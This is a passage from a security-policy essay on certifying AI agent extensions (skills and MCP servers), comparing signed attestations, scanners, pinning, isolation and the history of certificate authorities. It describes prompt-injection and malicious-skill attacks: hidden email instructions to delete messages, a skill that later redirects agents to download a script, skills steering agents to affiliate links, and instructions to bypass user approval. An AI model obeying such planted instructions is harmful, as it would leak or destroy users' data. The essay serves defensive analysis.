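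One argument for independent certifiers is that they can specialize. Judging an extension takes security skills that many registries and smaller platforms lack, and a firm that reviews extensions full-time will see the same tricks repeatedly. Nearly all the malicious skills in Koi's first audit seemed to belong to one campaign, so a reviewer who understood one could have recognized most of the rest. The work is also becoming more important. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a survey of 177,436 MCP tools, in which the share that could change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

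Another argument for independent certifiers is competition. If one certifier is slow, expensive or unfair, a developer can go to another, so no single company can shut out a rival's product. Users could stop trusting a careless certifier without giving up their agent.

One examination by a certifier could also replace the separate reviews that platform owners now require, but only if the platforms agreed on a format. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that a signed statement is useful only to clients that already know where to find it and how to check it.

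Much of what independent certification needs has already been proposed or is in early use. Three papers from 2026 each describe a way for software to check signed statements about agents' tools, and a scheme called AIUC-1 certifies whole agents.

### Attested admission of MCP servers

Metere works for Enclawed, which makes security-hardened agent software, and wanted the company's agent to use Google's MCP server for Gmail. Connecting in the usual way would have given the model every tool the server offered, including any tool for deleting messages.

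In Metere's design, an MCP server publishes a small signed file at a set web address. The file gives the server's identity, publisher and version, and a clearance level, which is the most sensitive kind of data the server may handle. It can also list the web addresses where the file is valid. The signature covers all of this. Before the agent uses any tool, the client checks that:

1. the file is readable and describes an MCP server
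2. it has a signature and names the signer's key
3. the key is on the client's list of accepted signers
4. the key has not expired
5. the signer may vouch for the clearance level in the file
6. the signature is valid
7. the clearance level is high enough for the data involved
8. the server's address is on the file's list, if there is one

The client stops at the first failure. Enclawed's strict version then refuses the connection, while its permissive version shows a warning.

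The fifth check would be useful in any system with many certifiers. A client could accept a small certifier for servers that handle internal memos but not for those that handle medical records, which would limit the damage a thief could do with that certifier's key. By contrast, a CA in a browser's root store can normally sign for any domain.

Even after a server passes, the client lets the agent use only the tools on that server's permitted list. It refuses calls to any other tool before sending them. Enclawed's list for Gmail includes searching messages and writing drafts. If an email contained hidden instructions to delete everything, the agent might try to obey, but the client would block the call.

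Metere had a language model invent 27,025 tool names to get past this list and forge 14,378 files, and the client rejected them all. This is reassuring about the code but is little evidence that the design is sound, since the client accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. A smaller set of tests was more useful because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a file to its server's address.

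In Enclawed, the organization that runs the agent chooses which signers to accept. Enclawed supplies three signers for development, and organizations replace them with their own for real use. The strict version locks the list when it starts, so a hijacked agent can't add a signer. In effect, each organization has its own small root store. A bank could put an outside certifier on its list, but the design doesn't require signers to be independent of the publisher.

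The signature doesn't cover the server's code or its tool definitions, so a server can change what a tool does and keep its attestation. Metere leaves this problem to separate monitoring software. A client can stop accepting a signer, but Metere lists revoking individual attestations as future work.

### Certificates that lapse when a skill changes

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) starts from a different problem. Suppose a company certifies an agent to write and test code, and the agent later installs a web browser tool. Its certificate stays valid even though the agent can now do much more.

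Zhou's certificate therefore contains a hash, or fingerprint, of a list of all the agent's tools. The list gives each tool's version, permissions and a hash of its source code. When the agent asks for access to something sensitive, such as a database password, a verifier follows the chain of signatures to an accepted root. It then computes the hash again from the tools the agent has at that moment, and the agent gets access only if the new hash matches the one in the certificate. The verifier also checks that the agent's trust level is high enough and that nobody has revoked the certificate.

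Adding one tool, or editing one line of a tool's code, makes the hashes differ. A person or organization must then approve the new set of tools. Zhou tested this on a group of five agents that made real calls to Claude. The system caught both an added tool and an altered one, and it raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. The checks and record-keeping together added about a hundredth of a second to a task that took a minute.

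For closed-source tools, however, the hash covers only the public description, so the developer of a remote MCP server could change the server's program without changing the hash. A skill that downloads its instructions on every run, like the one on ClawHub, would also keep the same hash if those instructions changed. Zhou proposes rerunning the agent's model on recorded inputs to see whether its behaviour has changed, but this can catch only changes that affect its behaviour on those inputs.

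The certificates form a tree, with a root CA at the top, people and organizations below it, and agents at the bottom. An agent can certify another agent but can't grant more authority than it has. Whoever sets up the verifier can choose its list of accepted roots. Zhou assumes that the CAs are honest and that nobody has broken into them.

The certificate describes one agent's whole set of tools, which is awkward for an outside certifier because users combine extensions in many ways. A certifier could more easily sign each extension separately and let the agent's owner approve the combination.

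### Tool records in a log

Acharya and Gupta would have each MCP server sign a record for every tool it offers. The record contains the time, the tool's version number, a hash of its definition and a hash of the other software it depends on. A log similar to Certificate Transparency would store all the records. Before each call, the client would check the signature, confirm that the definition was the one the user had approved, refuse any return to an older version, and compare the dependencies with a list of known good ones.

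Here the client accepts the server's own key, and the user in effect chooses the signer by approving the server. No outside party has examined the server or its tools, so the record is a publisher's statement about itself. It can show that a tool's definition hasn't changed since the user approved it, but a malicious developer could sign a malicious tool just as easily. Acharya and Gupta also acknowledge that a server could change what a tool does without changing its description.

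They calculate that their full design, which has three other layers of defence, would address 21 of 23 types of attack, but they haven't built it. An independent certifier could fit into the design by adding a second signature to each record, though someone would then have to decide which certifiers' signatures counted.

### AIUC-1, a working scheme for whole agents

AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that combines certification with insurance. AIUC is a separate company but has personal ties to Anthropic, a major platform owner. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, a former Anthropic employee leads AIUC and an Anthropic cofounder has invested in it.

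According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Certification usually takes four to ten weeks. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must go through technical testing at least every three months to keep it.

Outside firms do the auditing. Schellman, an accounting firm that specializes in technology, announced in February 2026 that it was the first authorized auditor. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit combined with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave.

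Sensiba says the agents it audits go through tests for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool use and invented answers, and their makers fix the problems found. Sensiba then compares all the evidence with the standard and writes a report for AIUC, which issues the certificate.

Certification can also help a company get insurance. The voice company ElevenLabs insured its agents this way, as Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports. AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million and are backed by outside insurers.

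The scheme is gaining support among accountants and their customers. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the professional body for American accountants partnered with AIUC in October. A month later, the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first company of its kind to earn the certificate, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

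All of this concerns agent products that companies sell to other companies, so applying AIUC-1 to skills or MCP servers would be an extrapolation. Auditors could test an extension for data leaks and prompt injection in much the same way, but the standard also covers matters such as incident response plans and checks on suppliers, and a student who publishes a skill has neither. Certifying the agent wouldn't be enough either, because its user may install a new skill the next day. AIUC has told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that the tools an agent depends on are among the risks worth tracking.

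### Certifiers under government supervision

Governments could also decide who is fit to certify. The European Union already does this for trust service providers, which include some CAs. A provider that wants "qualified" status pays an accredited body to audit it, and a national supervisor decides whether to grant the status. Each country publishes a list of its qualified providers, and EU law requires browsers to recognize their website certificates. A similar law for agent extensions would give the companies that make agents less control over which certifiers to accept. The supervisor would have no products to promote and wouldn't have to compete for publishers' business.

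The supervisor must also be independent of the certifier, which was not the case in India in 2014. The National Informatics Centre (NIC), a government body, ran a CA under the supervision of India's Controller of Certifying Authorities. Microsoft accepted the Controller's root certificates, so most Windows programs trusted whatever NIC signed. Firefox was an exception because it used its own root store, which didn't include the Controller's certificates.

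Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) dates the first unauthorized certificate to 25 June. On 2 July Google discovered unauthorized certificates for several of its domains, blocked them in Chrome and alerted the Indian authorities and Microsoft. By the next day the Controller had revoked the certificates that NIC used for signing. On 8 July the Controller told Google that someone had compromised NIC's issuing process and that only four certificates were bad. But Google already knew of others, and concluded that "the scope of the breach is unknown". It decided to restrict the Controller's root in Chrome to seven Indian domains, including gov.in, and their subdomains.

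*In the Wake of Unauthorized Certificate Issuance by the Indian CA NIC* (Wilson, 2014) examined how NIC had been supervised. NIC and the Controller belonged to the same government department, and the Controller approved NIC's auditor. The auditor, a private consulting firm, had declared in 2010 that the Controller's requirements were equivalent to WebTrust, the usual audit standard for commercial CAs, but Wilson couldn't tell from the available documents whether this was true. The Controller's guidelines for issuing website certificates were two pages long. NIC also appeared not to have followed the network security rules that the industry had adopted after an earlier breach.

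Wilson was writing for a group of commercial CAs, which had an interest in criticizing government ones. He also did not show that the shared department had caused the breach. But the Controller was investigating another part of its own department, and it undercounted the bad certificates.

Wilson thought governments could still run CAs if they met commercial standards, and that government CAs that couldn't meet them should sign only for their own governments' domains. Clients could limit state certifiers of agent extensions in the same way, for example by accepting a ministry's signature only on tools for using that country's public services.

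### Costs, updates and lenient certifiers

Certification could be too expensive for small publishers. Aguardic, which writes about compliance with AIUC-1, counts six requirements for quarterly outside testing and says this testing is the most expensive part. ElevenLabs announced its certificate after raising $500 million. Someone who gives away a small skill would probably not pay for even a much cheaper examination, and if clients accepted only certified extensions, many free ones would lose their users.

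The publisher doesn't have to pay for certification. Google has never published an attestation for Enclawed, so Enclawed signed its own description of the Gmail server, listing the permitted tools, and its agent accepts that instead. A bank could likewise hire a certifier to examine a free skill that its staff wanted to use. Other companies could then rely on the result, although each would have a reason to wait for another to pay first.

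Updates are a harder problem. The copied skills on skills.sh turned malicious within a week of appearing there. If certifiers had tested them every three months, the skills could have kept valid certificates for weeks afterwards. A certificate containing a hash of the whole folder would have stopped matching as soon as the attacker added the new file, but every honest update would also void such a certificate.

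Zhou replies that issuing new certificates takes little computing time. An agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificates a year. At less than a ten-thousandth of a second each, they would take at most about a twentieth of a second in total, but this leaves out the time needed to examine the updates. If a certifier spent just one hour on each update, a single agent would require 520 hours of work a year, or about a quarter of a full-time job. Zhou also suggests certificates that cover a range of versions, which would save work but let unexamined updates through.

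Docker's method of reviewing only what has changed is more promising. A certifier could review each change once for everyone who uses the extension, which would spread the cost. This would work only for extensions whose code the certifier could see.

The most serious objection is that publishers who pay for their own examinations would choose lenient certifiers. The record of CAs offers evidence of how often this happens. Supporters of AIUC-1 can reply that the auditor doesn't issue the certificate, and that insurers lose money if certified agents fail. Insurers therefore have a reason to insist on strict audits.

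AIUC's incentives are more mixed. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that AIUC earns a commission on a partner insurer's business and doesn't carry the full risk. AIUC also publishes the standard and issues the certificates. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, its team helps companies fix gaps before the audit. So AIUC could gain from certifying more agents while others paid for most of the failures.

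Some auditors want more scrutiny of their own profession. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit if accreditation became compulsory. Makers of agent software have no shared root programme for certifiers of extensions, so each would have to judge the certifiers itself or let its customers choose them, as Enclawed does.

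## The case for relying on no one's approval

Platform owners and certifiers offer to judge how an extension will behave. Some security researchers doubt that anyone can do this reliably. They advise users to choose their own sources, pin the exact version of everything they install, and limit what each extension can access so that a bad one does little harm.

The security firm Trail of Bits presents much of this case in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), arguing that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious content in a skill. A skill can mix code, data and plain language in any combination, and an instruction that is harmless on one company's network may be dangerous on another's. Also, if anyone can run a scanner, an attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes.

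Legitimate skills can look alarming too. Anthropic's skills for Office documents contain a script that loads extra code into LibreOffice, a free office program, to get around a restriction in some sandboxes. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. A scanner that blocked such scripts would block useful skills, but one that allowed them would also allow skills that use the same technique to steal.

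*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) concludes "Trust Only Yourself" and recommends that people write their own skills. Writing your own is realistic for many office tasks, since a skill is mostly text, but writing an MCP server is a much bigger job.

### How ClawHub checks skills

ClawHub added a security review after security companies reported the first attacks, and by the end of May 2026 it had a fairly elaborate system. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe how it works:

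1. VirusTotal, a service that combines about seventy antivirus engines, checks the skill's files and web addresses for known malware.
2. A program with fixed rules looks for dangerous commands, exposed passwords and similar patterns.
3. SkillSpector, the scanner from NVIDIA's own release process, checks the instructions and the powers they require.
4. ClawScan, which runs on a language model, reads all three results along with information about the skill's origin. It rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

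Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own tools. They published the results of three scanners for 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but in 81.9% of those cases only one did. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. ClawScan rated 25,504 skills suspicious and 206 malicious.

Koc and colleagues see the disagreement as a reason to use several scanners, because each one looks for something different. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills ClawScan rated malicious. SkillSpector flagged 6.8% of those skills, but 75.3% of the ones ClawScan rated suspicious. The 6.8% is hard to interpret because the data contains no SkillSpector result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills.

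ClawScan's ratings are automated too, so these figures can't show which scanner was right. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) therefore compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers with security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. Of the skills they thought needed a closer look, a scanner based on a language model had flagged about 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the fixed rules 22%. The reviewers also thought about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed needed a closer look.

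Many of those skills weren't malicious, because the reviewers also flagged other concerns, such as privacy or money. The percentages are estimates for 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so they may not hold for the rest of ClawHub.

Scanners also raise many false alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33. The researchers also examined a separate sample, drawn from several sources, of 2,887 cases in which two scanners had both flagged a skill. When they compared each skill with the software project it came from, only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. An attacker could build an honest-looking project around a bad skill, so the true number may be higher, but most of the flags were probably mistakes.

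Unit 42 looked for attacks that ClawHub had missed. Between February and May 2026, it found five malicious skills that VirusTotal and ClawScan hadn't blocked. Two of them appeared on 17 May, posing as assistants for financial traders. They used the same fake "prerequisite" that Koi had found in hundreds of skills in February, yet ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other. JFrog had publicly reported another of the five in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

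The remaining two skills made money in ways that a malware scanner may not look for. One gave financial advice and told the agent always to use links that could earn its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate a token's price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so these five examples don't show how many attacks got through.

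### Testing scanners on known attacks

Trail of Bits reported in June 2026 that it had built four malicious skills to test the scanners behind popular marketplaces. It got malicious skills past ClawHub's system, Cisco's scanner and all three services that skills.sh uses, which come from Gen, Socket and Snyk. Three of the skills took less than an hour to design and build, and the fourth took a few hours. The firm designed its skills to evade the scanners, so the test shows what a determined attacker can do but not how often ordinary attacks succeed.

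Adversa AI, another security company, also measured error rates. It tested eight open-source scanners and got a malicious skill past every one. It then ran seven of them on a public collection of 3,797 malicious samples and 4,000 real, harmless skills, leaving out skillcop because it relies entirely on a language model.

| Scanner | Malicious samples it caught | Harmless skills it wrongly flagged |
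|---|---|---|
| skill-security-scan | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| claude-skill-antivirus | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | 43.8% | 20.9% |
| HackMyAgent | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | 33.0% | 8.6% |
| ai-skill-scanner | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Mondoo skillcheck | 0% | 0% |

Adversa makes a competing scanner, which makes these results less certain. It also turned off the optional language-model stages in tools such as Cisco's and NVIDIA's, so their full versions might do better. Mondoo's tool looks skills up in an online database, but Adversa ran its tests offline. About 13% of the malicious samples were empty folders, which no scanner could have identified as malicious from their contents.

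Adversa points out that on a common measure of accuracy, a program that flagged every skill would have beaten all seven scanners. This comparison makes the scanners look worse than they are, because nearly half the samples were malicious. In a registry where only one skill in fifty is malicious, flagging everything would be useless. At the rates in the table, about 7% of the skills Cisco's scanner flagged in such a registry would be malicious, compared with 2% of skills picked at random.

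Adversa's tests of its own scanner support the point about attackers moving last. The scanner had missed only three attacks in a fixed set of tests, but when Adversa had AI agents invent new attacks, it caught 13 out of 191 (7%). After a round of fixes, it caught 48%.

### What a pass is worth

Even a much better scanner would let some malicious skills through. Suppose a registry has 50,000 skills and 1,000 of them, or 2%, are malicious, which is close to the share that Snyk's researchers confirmed by hand on ClawHub. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags only 5% of the legitimate ones would still miss 100 malicious skills and flag 2,450 legitimate ones.

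| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 2,450 | 3,350 |
| Passed | 100 | 46,550 | 46,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

A user who picks a passed skill at random has about a 1 in 467 chance of getting a malicious one, compared with 1 in 50 without the scanner. This is a large improvement, but 100 malicious skills now carry a pass that may make users less careful. The risk also grows with the number of skills installed, so a company that installed 300 different passed skills would have a 47% chance of having at least one malicious one.

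Real scanners may do far worse. At the error rates Adversa measured for Cisco's scanner, 670 malicious skills would pass, and the user would have about a 1 in 68 chance of picking one.

Nearly three-quarters of the flagged skills are legitimate, so the registry can't simply delete them all. Reviewing all 3,350 at half an hour each would take 1,675 hours, or most of a year's work for one person.

The example assumes that users choose skills at random. In practice, attackers promote their skills, so a malicious skill that passes may reach far more people than a typical honest one.

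### The AIR experiment

The security company AIR tried this in an experiment published in June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR made a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a skill marketplace on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The marketplace accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones on skills.sh.

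The scanners were right about the files. Hoppe read the skill's main file, which was still on GitHub in September, and found no malicious code. The file directed the agent to set up Stitch by following a documentation page on a domain that AIR controlled, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used all the access the agent had.

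AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, but nobody has confirmed that count. AIR was also launching a marketplace for vetted skills, so a large number was good publicity. The same caution applies to its claim, reported by SiliconANGLE, that more than 17,800 public add-ons took instructions from unverified outside sources. AIR says those add-ons had 6.7 million installations.

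Even if the real count was much smaller, the experiment is informative because a certifier who followed the link in the first week would have found only Google's documentation. A careful reviewer might have noticed that the domain wasn't Google's, but only by checking where Google hosts Stitch.

### Pinning, waiting periods and private catalogues

Users can protect themselves against some changes to a skill by pinning it. The client records a hash of the whole folder at installation and refuses any later copy with a different hash until the user approves the change. People who had pinned the copied Paperclip skills early enough would have kept the harmless version.

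Pinning also helps when someone else takes over a project. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two marketplaces that depended on seven abandoned GitHub projects. A stranger could have registered the old owner's name and put different files at the same address. A client that had pinned the original files would have rejected the replacements. The researchers want marketplaces to keep fixed copies of skills instead of linking to files that can change.

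Pinning would not have stopped AIR's attack, though, because the skill's files stayed the same. It also can't keep the code on a remote MCP server from changing. If the pinned version has a security flaw, the user keeps the flaw until they accept an update, which they then have to check.

A waiting period is even simpler. The client refuses any release that is less than, say, three days old, which gives other people time to find problems. The JavaScript package manager pnpm already has a setting for this. A one-day wait would have protected users from the malicious Python packages in the Paperclip attack, but not from the skills, which stayed up for weeks. Waiting works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime and the registry acts on what they find. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the client makes an exception for them.

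Companies can set up a private catalogue of the extensions that employees' agents may install. Trail of Bits recommends this over public marketplaces for any agent that handles sensitive work. Anthropic lets organizations manage their own set of plugins for some of its products.

Adversa suggests that a company's reviewers list every outside address a skill contacts, check that each belongs to the service the skill claims to use, and compare the list again after every update. These checks would have had a good chance of catching AIR's skill, because the documentation page didn't belong to Google.

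### Signed tools that leak data

A user can choose a source carefully, pin a release and still install an extension that was malicious from the start. The remaining defence is to limit what the extension can do. One common limit is a list of outside addresses that a tool is allowed to contact. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, November 2026) showed why such a list may not be enough.

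Researchers built MCP tools that had valid signatures and did their advertised jobs but also contained hidden code. In the paper's example, one tool reads scanned documents by sending them to an outside service that is allowed to receive invoices but not salary records. The agent gives the tool a salary sheet in one call and an invoice in a later call. The hidden code saves the salary sheet and sends it along with the invoice. The service's address is on the permitted list, so the request goes through.

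The researchers tried this tool with MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta. With its strongest controls on, MCPGuard blocked every direct transfer to an address that wasn't on the list. But the tool leaked protected data through the permitted service in every trial, under all seven MCPGuard configurations. MCPGuard is designed to control where a tool sends data, not which data it sends.

Restarting the tool before every call would erase the saved salary sheet. But restarting wouldn't help if the agent supplied both documents in the same call, because the hidden code could combine them immediately.

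The researchers' solution is to give the part of the tool that contacts each service only the documents that the service may see. They call it germline execution, and it works like this:

1. The agent's software starts the tool in a clean process that never receives the user's data.
2. When the agent calls the tool, a separate program called the broker works out which documents each possible recipient may see. Recipients include outside services and the agent itself.
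3. The broker groups recipients with the same permissions. For each group it makes a temporary copy of the clean process and supplies only the permitted documents.
4. The copies can't contact the internet themselves. The broker sends a request to a service only if it comes from that service's copy.
5. The broker destroys the copies when they finish.

If a call includes both an invoice and a salary sheet, the copy of the extension that can contact the scanning service receives only the invoice. A second copy receives both documents and returns its result to the agent, but the broker never forwards this copy's requests to the service. The hidden code still runs in both copies, but it can't send the salary sheet to the service.

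The researchers tested the design and several alternatives on 51 attacks, running each attack three times.

| Defence | Runs that leaked data, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 (74.5%) |
| Signature check and labels that track sensitive data | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and addresses | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with one copy that receives everything | 9 (5.9%) |
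| Full germline execution | 0 |

The 5.9% comes from a deliberately weakened version of the researchers' own design, so the best existing approach leaked in 9.8% of runs. Testing the tools in advance was also unreliable. Three trial calls with decoy data identified only 28 of the 52 releases with hidden code.

The protection added little delay. Most ordinary calls needed only one copy, and those took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers worked without changes to their code.

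Aun and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves, and their test counted only leaks of specially marked data, so the zero doesn't rule out other leaks. They also give a mathematical proof that what a service receives can't depend on the contents of documents it isn't allowed to see. The proof assumes that:

- the copies can communicate only through the broker
- the clean process really contains no user data
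- the operating system, the broker, the signature check and the company's access rules are all correct
- document names and the other details of a call are safe for every recipient to see
- the broker treats any reply from a service as if it might contain everything that service may see

The proof doesn't cover timing, so a tool might still reveal something by when it sends a request. It also covers only leaks, so a malicious tool could still send a destructive command to a service it was allowed to use.

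A company with existing rules about who may see which documents could adapt them for this system, but few home users have labelled their files. The design protects against hidden code in tools, but many malicious skills contain only instructions for the agent. If a skill's instructions lead the agent to misuse a permitted tool, other controls have to stop it, such as asking the user before sending a message.

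### Replies to this view

The most obvious objection is that most people can't do all this. Unit 42 recommends checking a skill's source files line by line, but AIR aimed its advertisement at people who were unlikely to do so. They can't rely on other users' opinions either. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the skills on ClawHub had no stars and no comments. About 85% of the skills they could read showed signs of abilities such as running commands or using the internet.

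Client makers could spare users some of the setup by turning on pinning, waiting periods and isolation for everyone. Browsers already confine web pages without asking visitors to set anything up. This is probably the best answer for ordinary users, though they would have to rely on the client maker to choose sensible limits.

Choosing a source also means trusting someone's judgement. Trail of Bits tells readers not to leave the decision to a scanner, then recommends a collection of skills it selected itself. A security team that runs a private catalogue is also an attestor, and the company's employees are the relying parties. Even a popular source can make mistakes, as the marketplace that accepted AIR's skill did.

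Few supporters of this view would therefore do without attestors entirely. They would let users or their employers choose whom to trust and change their minds later, much as organizations that use Enclawed choose their own list of signers. People who write all their own skills can avoid the problem, but they give up the benefit of other people's work.

The last reply is that imperfect scanners are still useful because they make crude attacks harder to spread, and many attacks on skills have been crude. Unit 42 says that ClawHub removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues found many false alarms but don't conclude that scanners are unnecessary. Trail of Bits itself accepts that better scanners would help "at the margins".

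Scanners may also have room to improve. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners on instructions that weaken human oversight, such as telling an agent to act without the user's approval. The better scanner scored 0.36 out of 1 on a measure that is high only if a scanner finds most of these instructions and raises few false alarms. The language model behind the scanners scored 0.65 when the researchers asked it directly about oversight instead of asking whether the skill was malicious. Scanner makers could adopt the more direct question quickly, though attackers could then test their skills against the improved scanners.

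## Whether paid certifiers keep their standards

A publisher who pays a certifier to examine an extension wants it to pass. The people who install the extension want an accurate result, but they don't choose the certifier and can't easily tell a careful examination from a quick one. If the extension steals their passwords, they suffer most of the harm, and the certifier keeps its fee. A lenient certifier could therefore win business from a strict one, which might have to lower its standards to survive.

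CAs have worked under much the same arrangement since the 1990s, in which website owners buy the certificates and visitors rely on them. The CAs' record partly supports this worry, though they haven't competed quite as one would expect.

### What buyers of website certificates pay for

Any accepted CA can normally sign for any domain, so a bank gains little protection by choosing a careful one. An attacker can try to get a certificate in the bank's name from the most careless CA. Certificates of the same type also work equally well in a browser. One might therefore expect website owners to buy the cheapest, and CAs to keep lowering their prices and checking less.

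Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, looked for this "race to the bottom" and didn't find it. They took about 1.5 million valid certificates from a scan of the public internet that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, completed in 2010. They compared the CAs' market shares with the prices the CAs listed on their websites in February 2013.

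| Type of certificate | What the CA checks | Lowest price for a year | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-validated | Control of the domain | $0 | $249 | $81 |
| Organization-validated | The domain and the organization behind it | $38 | $1,172 | $258 |
| Extended validation | The same, more thoroughly | $100 | $1,520 | $622 |

Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo together had more than three-quarters of the market, and later scans, which covered about twice as many certificates, showed a similar concentration. Low prices didn't reliably attract customers. GoDaddy sold extended-validation certificates for about a tenth of what the market leaders charged, but it had only about 5% of that business.

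Large companies were paying for help with managing thousands of certificates, a well-known supplier they could point to if something went wrong, and a CA that browsers were unlikely to expel. When the Dutch CA DigiNotar collapsed after a break-in in 2011, its customers had about a week to replace tens of thousands of certificates. Browser makers would hesitate to force the customers of a market leader to do the same, because so many websites would stop working. Buying from a big CA could therefore be sensible even if its security was no better.

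These findings are evidence against a simple price war, but they provide little evidence about standards, because Asghari and colleagues measured prices and market shares, not how carefully CAs checked applicants. An expensive CA could still be careless. Asghari and colleagues concluded that buyers were paying for the perception of security and had no good way to compare it with actual security.

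### WoSign and StartCom

In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese CA, was breaking the industry's rules in a way that suited its customers. WoSign was still issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing method of computing the fingerprint that a CA signs. The rules banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016 because security researchers expected attackers to become able to make two certificates with the same fingerprint. A CA's signature on a harmless certificate would then also be valid for a forged one. Some businesses still wanted SHA-1 certificates, often because they had old equipment that couldn't use the replacement.

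Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, but the CA fills in that date itself. WoSign issued certificates in 2016 with start dates in December 2015, and browsers accepted them. Mozilla found three that contained timestamps from public logs dated 2016. According to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, WoSign first denied the backdating and later admitted to 64 cases.

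The approved way to get a late SHA-1 certificate took a lot of work. The SSL Store's *Root Programs Still Deciding the Fate of WoSign* suggests that WoSign offered its customers an easier route. The customers got their certificates, but the risk of forged certificates fell on internet users who had probably never heard of WoSign.

WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. It had not disclosed the purchase, although Mozilla required CAs to disclose changes of ownership. StartCom appeared to have backdated certificates too. The Register (2016) cites one for Tyro, an Australian payments company.

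Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had deliberately broken the rules and that managers at both CAs had tried to mislead browser makers about the purchase. WoSign (2016) argued that some of the problems on Mozilla's list didn't violate the rules, but said it had applied fixes anyway. Mozilla and Google then stopped accepting new certificates from both CAs.

One case can't show how common such favours are. Log timestamps in WoSign's certificates revealed the backdating because they contradicted the certificates' start dates, but other favours may leave no such evidence.

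### What an audit covers

WoSign had passed its audits. A CA normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor, like the CA, has a reason to please its customer.

The usual audit produces a WebTrust report, in which the auditor gives an opinion on whether the CA's own description of its controls was fair in all important respects over a past period, usually a year. The opinion does not guarantee that every certificate was correct.

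Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence, so they can easily miss a small number of bad certificates. Suppose a CA issued 100,000 certificates in a year and backdated 64 of them. An auditor who picked 500 at random would have about a 27% chance of including at least one backdated certificate. The auditor would then have to notice the backdating, even though the start date looked normal.

Auditors also depend on what the CA tells them. In its comments on WoSign, Mozilla wrote that a CA is responsible for disclosing problems to its auditors, who aren't responsible for discovering them. WoSign did disclose some problems. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* notes that one audit report covered 1,132 SHA-1 certificates with expiry dates later than the rules recommended. An audit is therefore much less useful when a CA hides its mistakes than when it discloses them.

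An audit firm can also lose business by being careless. SecurityWeek reports that Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several violations in WoSign's certificates. But Mozilla did this only after its own investigation showed that the audits were inadequate. DigiNotar had also passed regular audits before its break-in.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

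The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Starting in 1996, the state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could close a plant for breaking the limits and could ban a dishonest auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

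Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
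2. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said.
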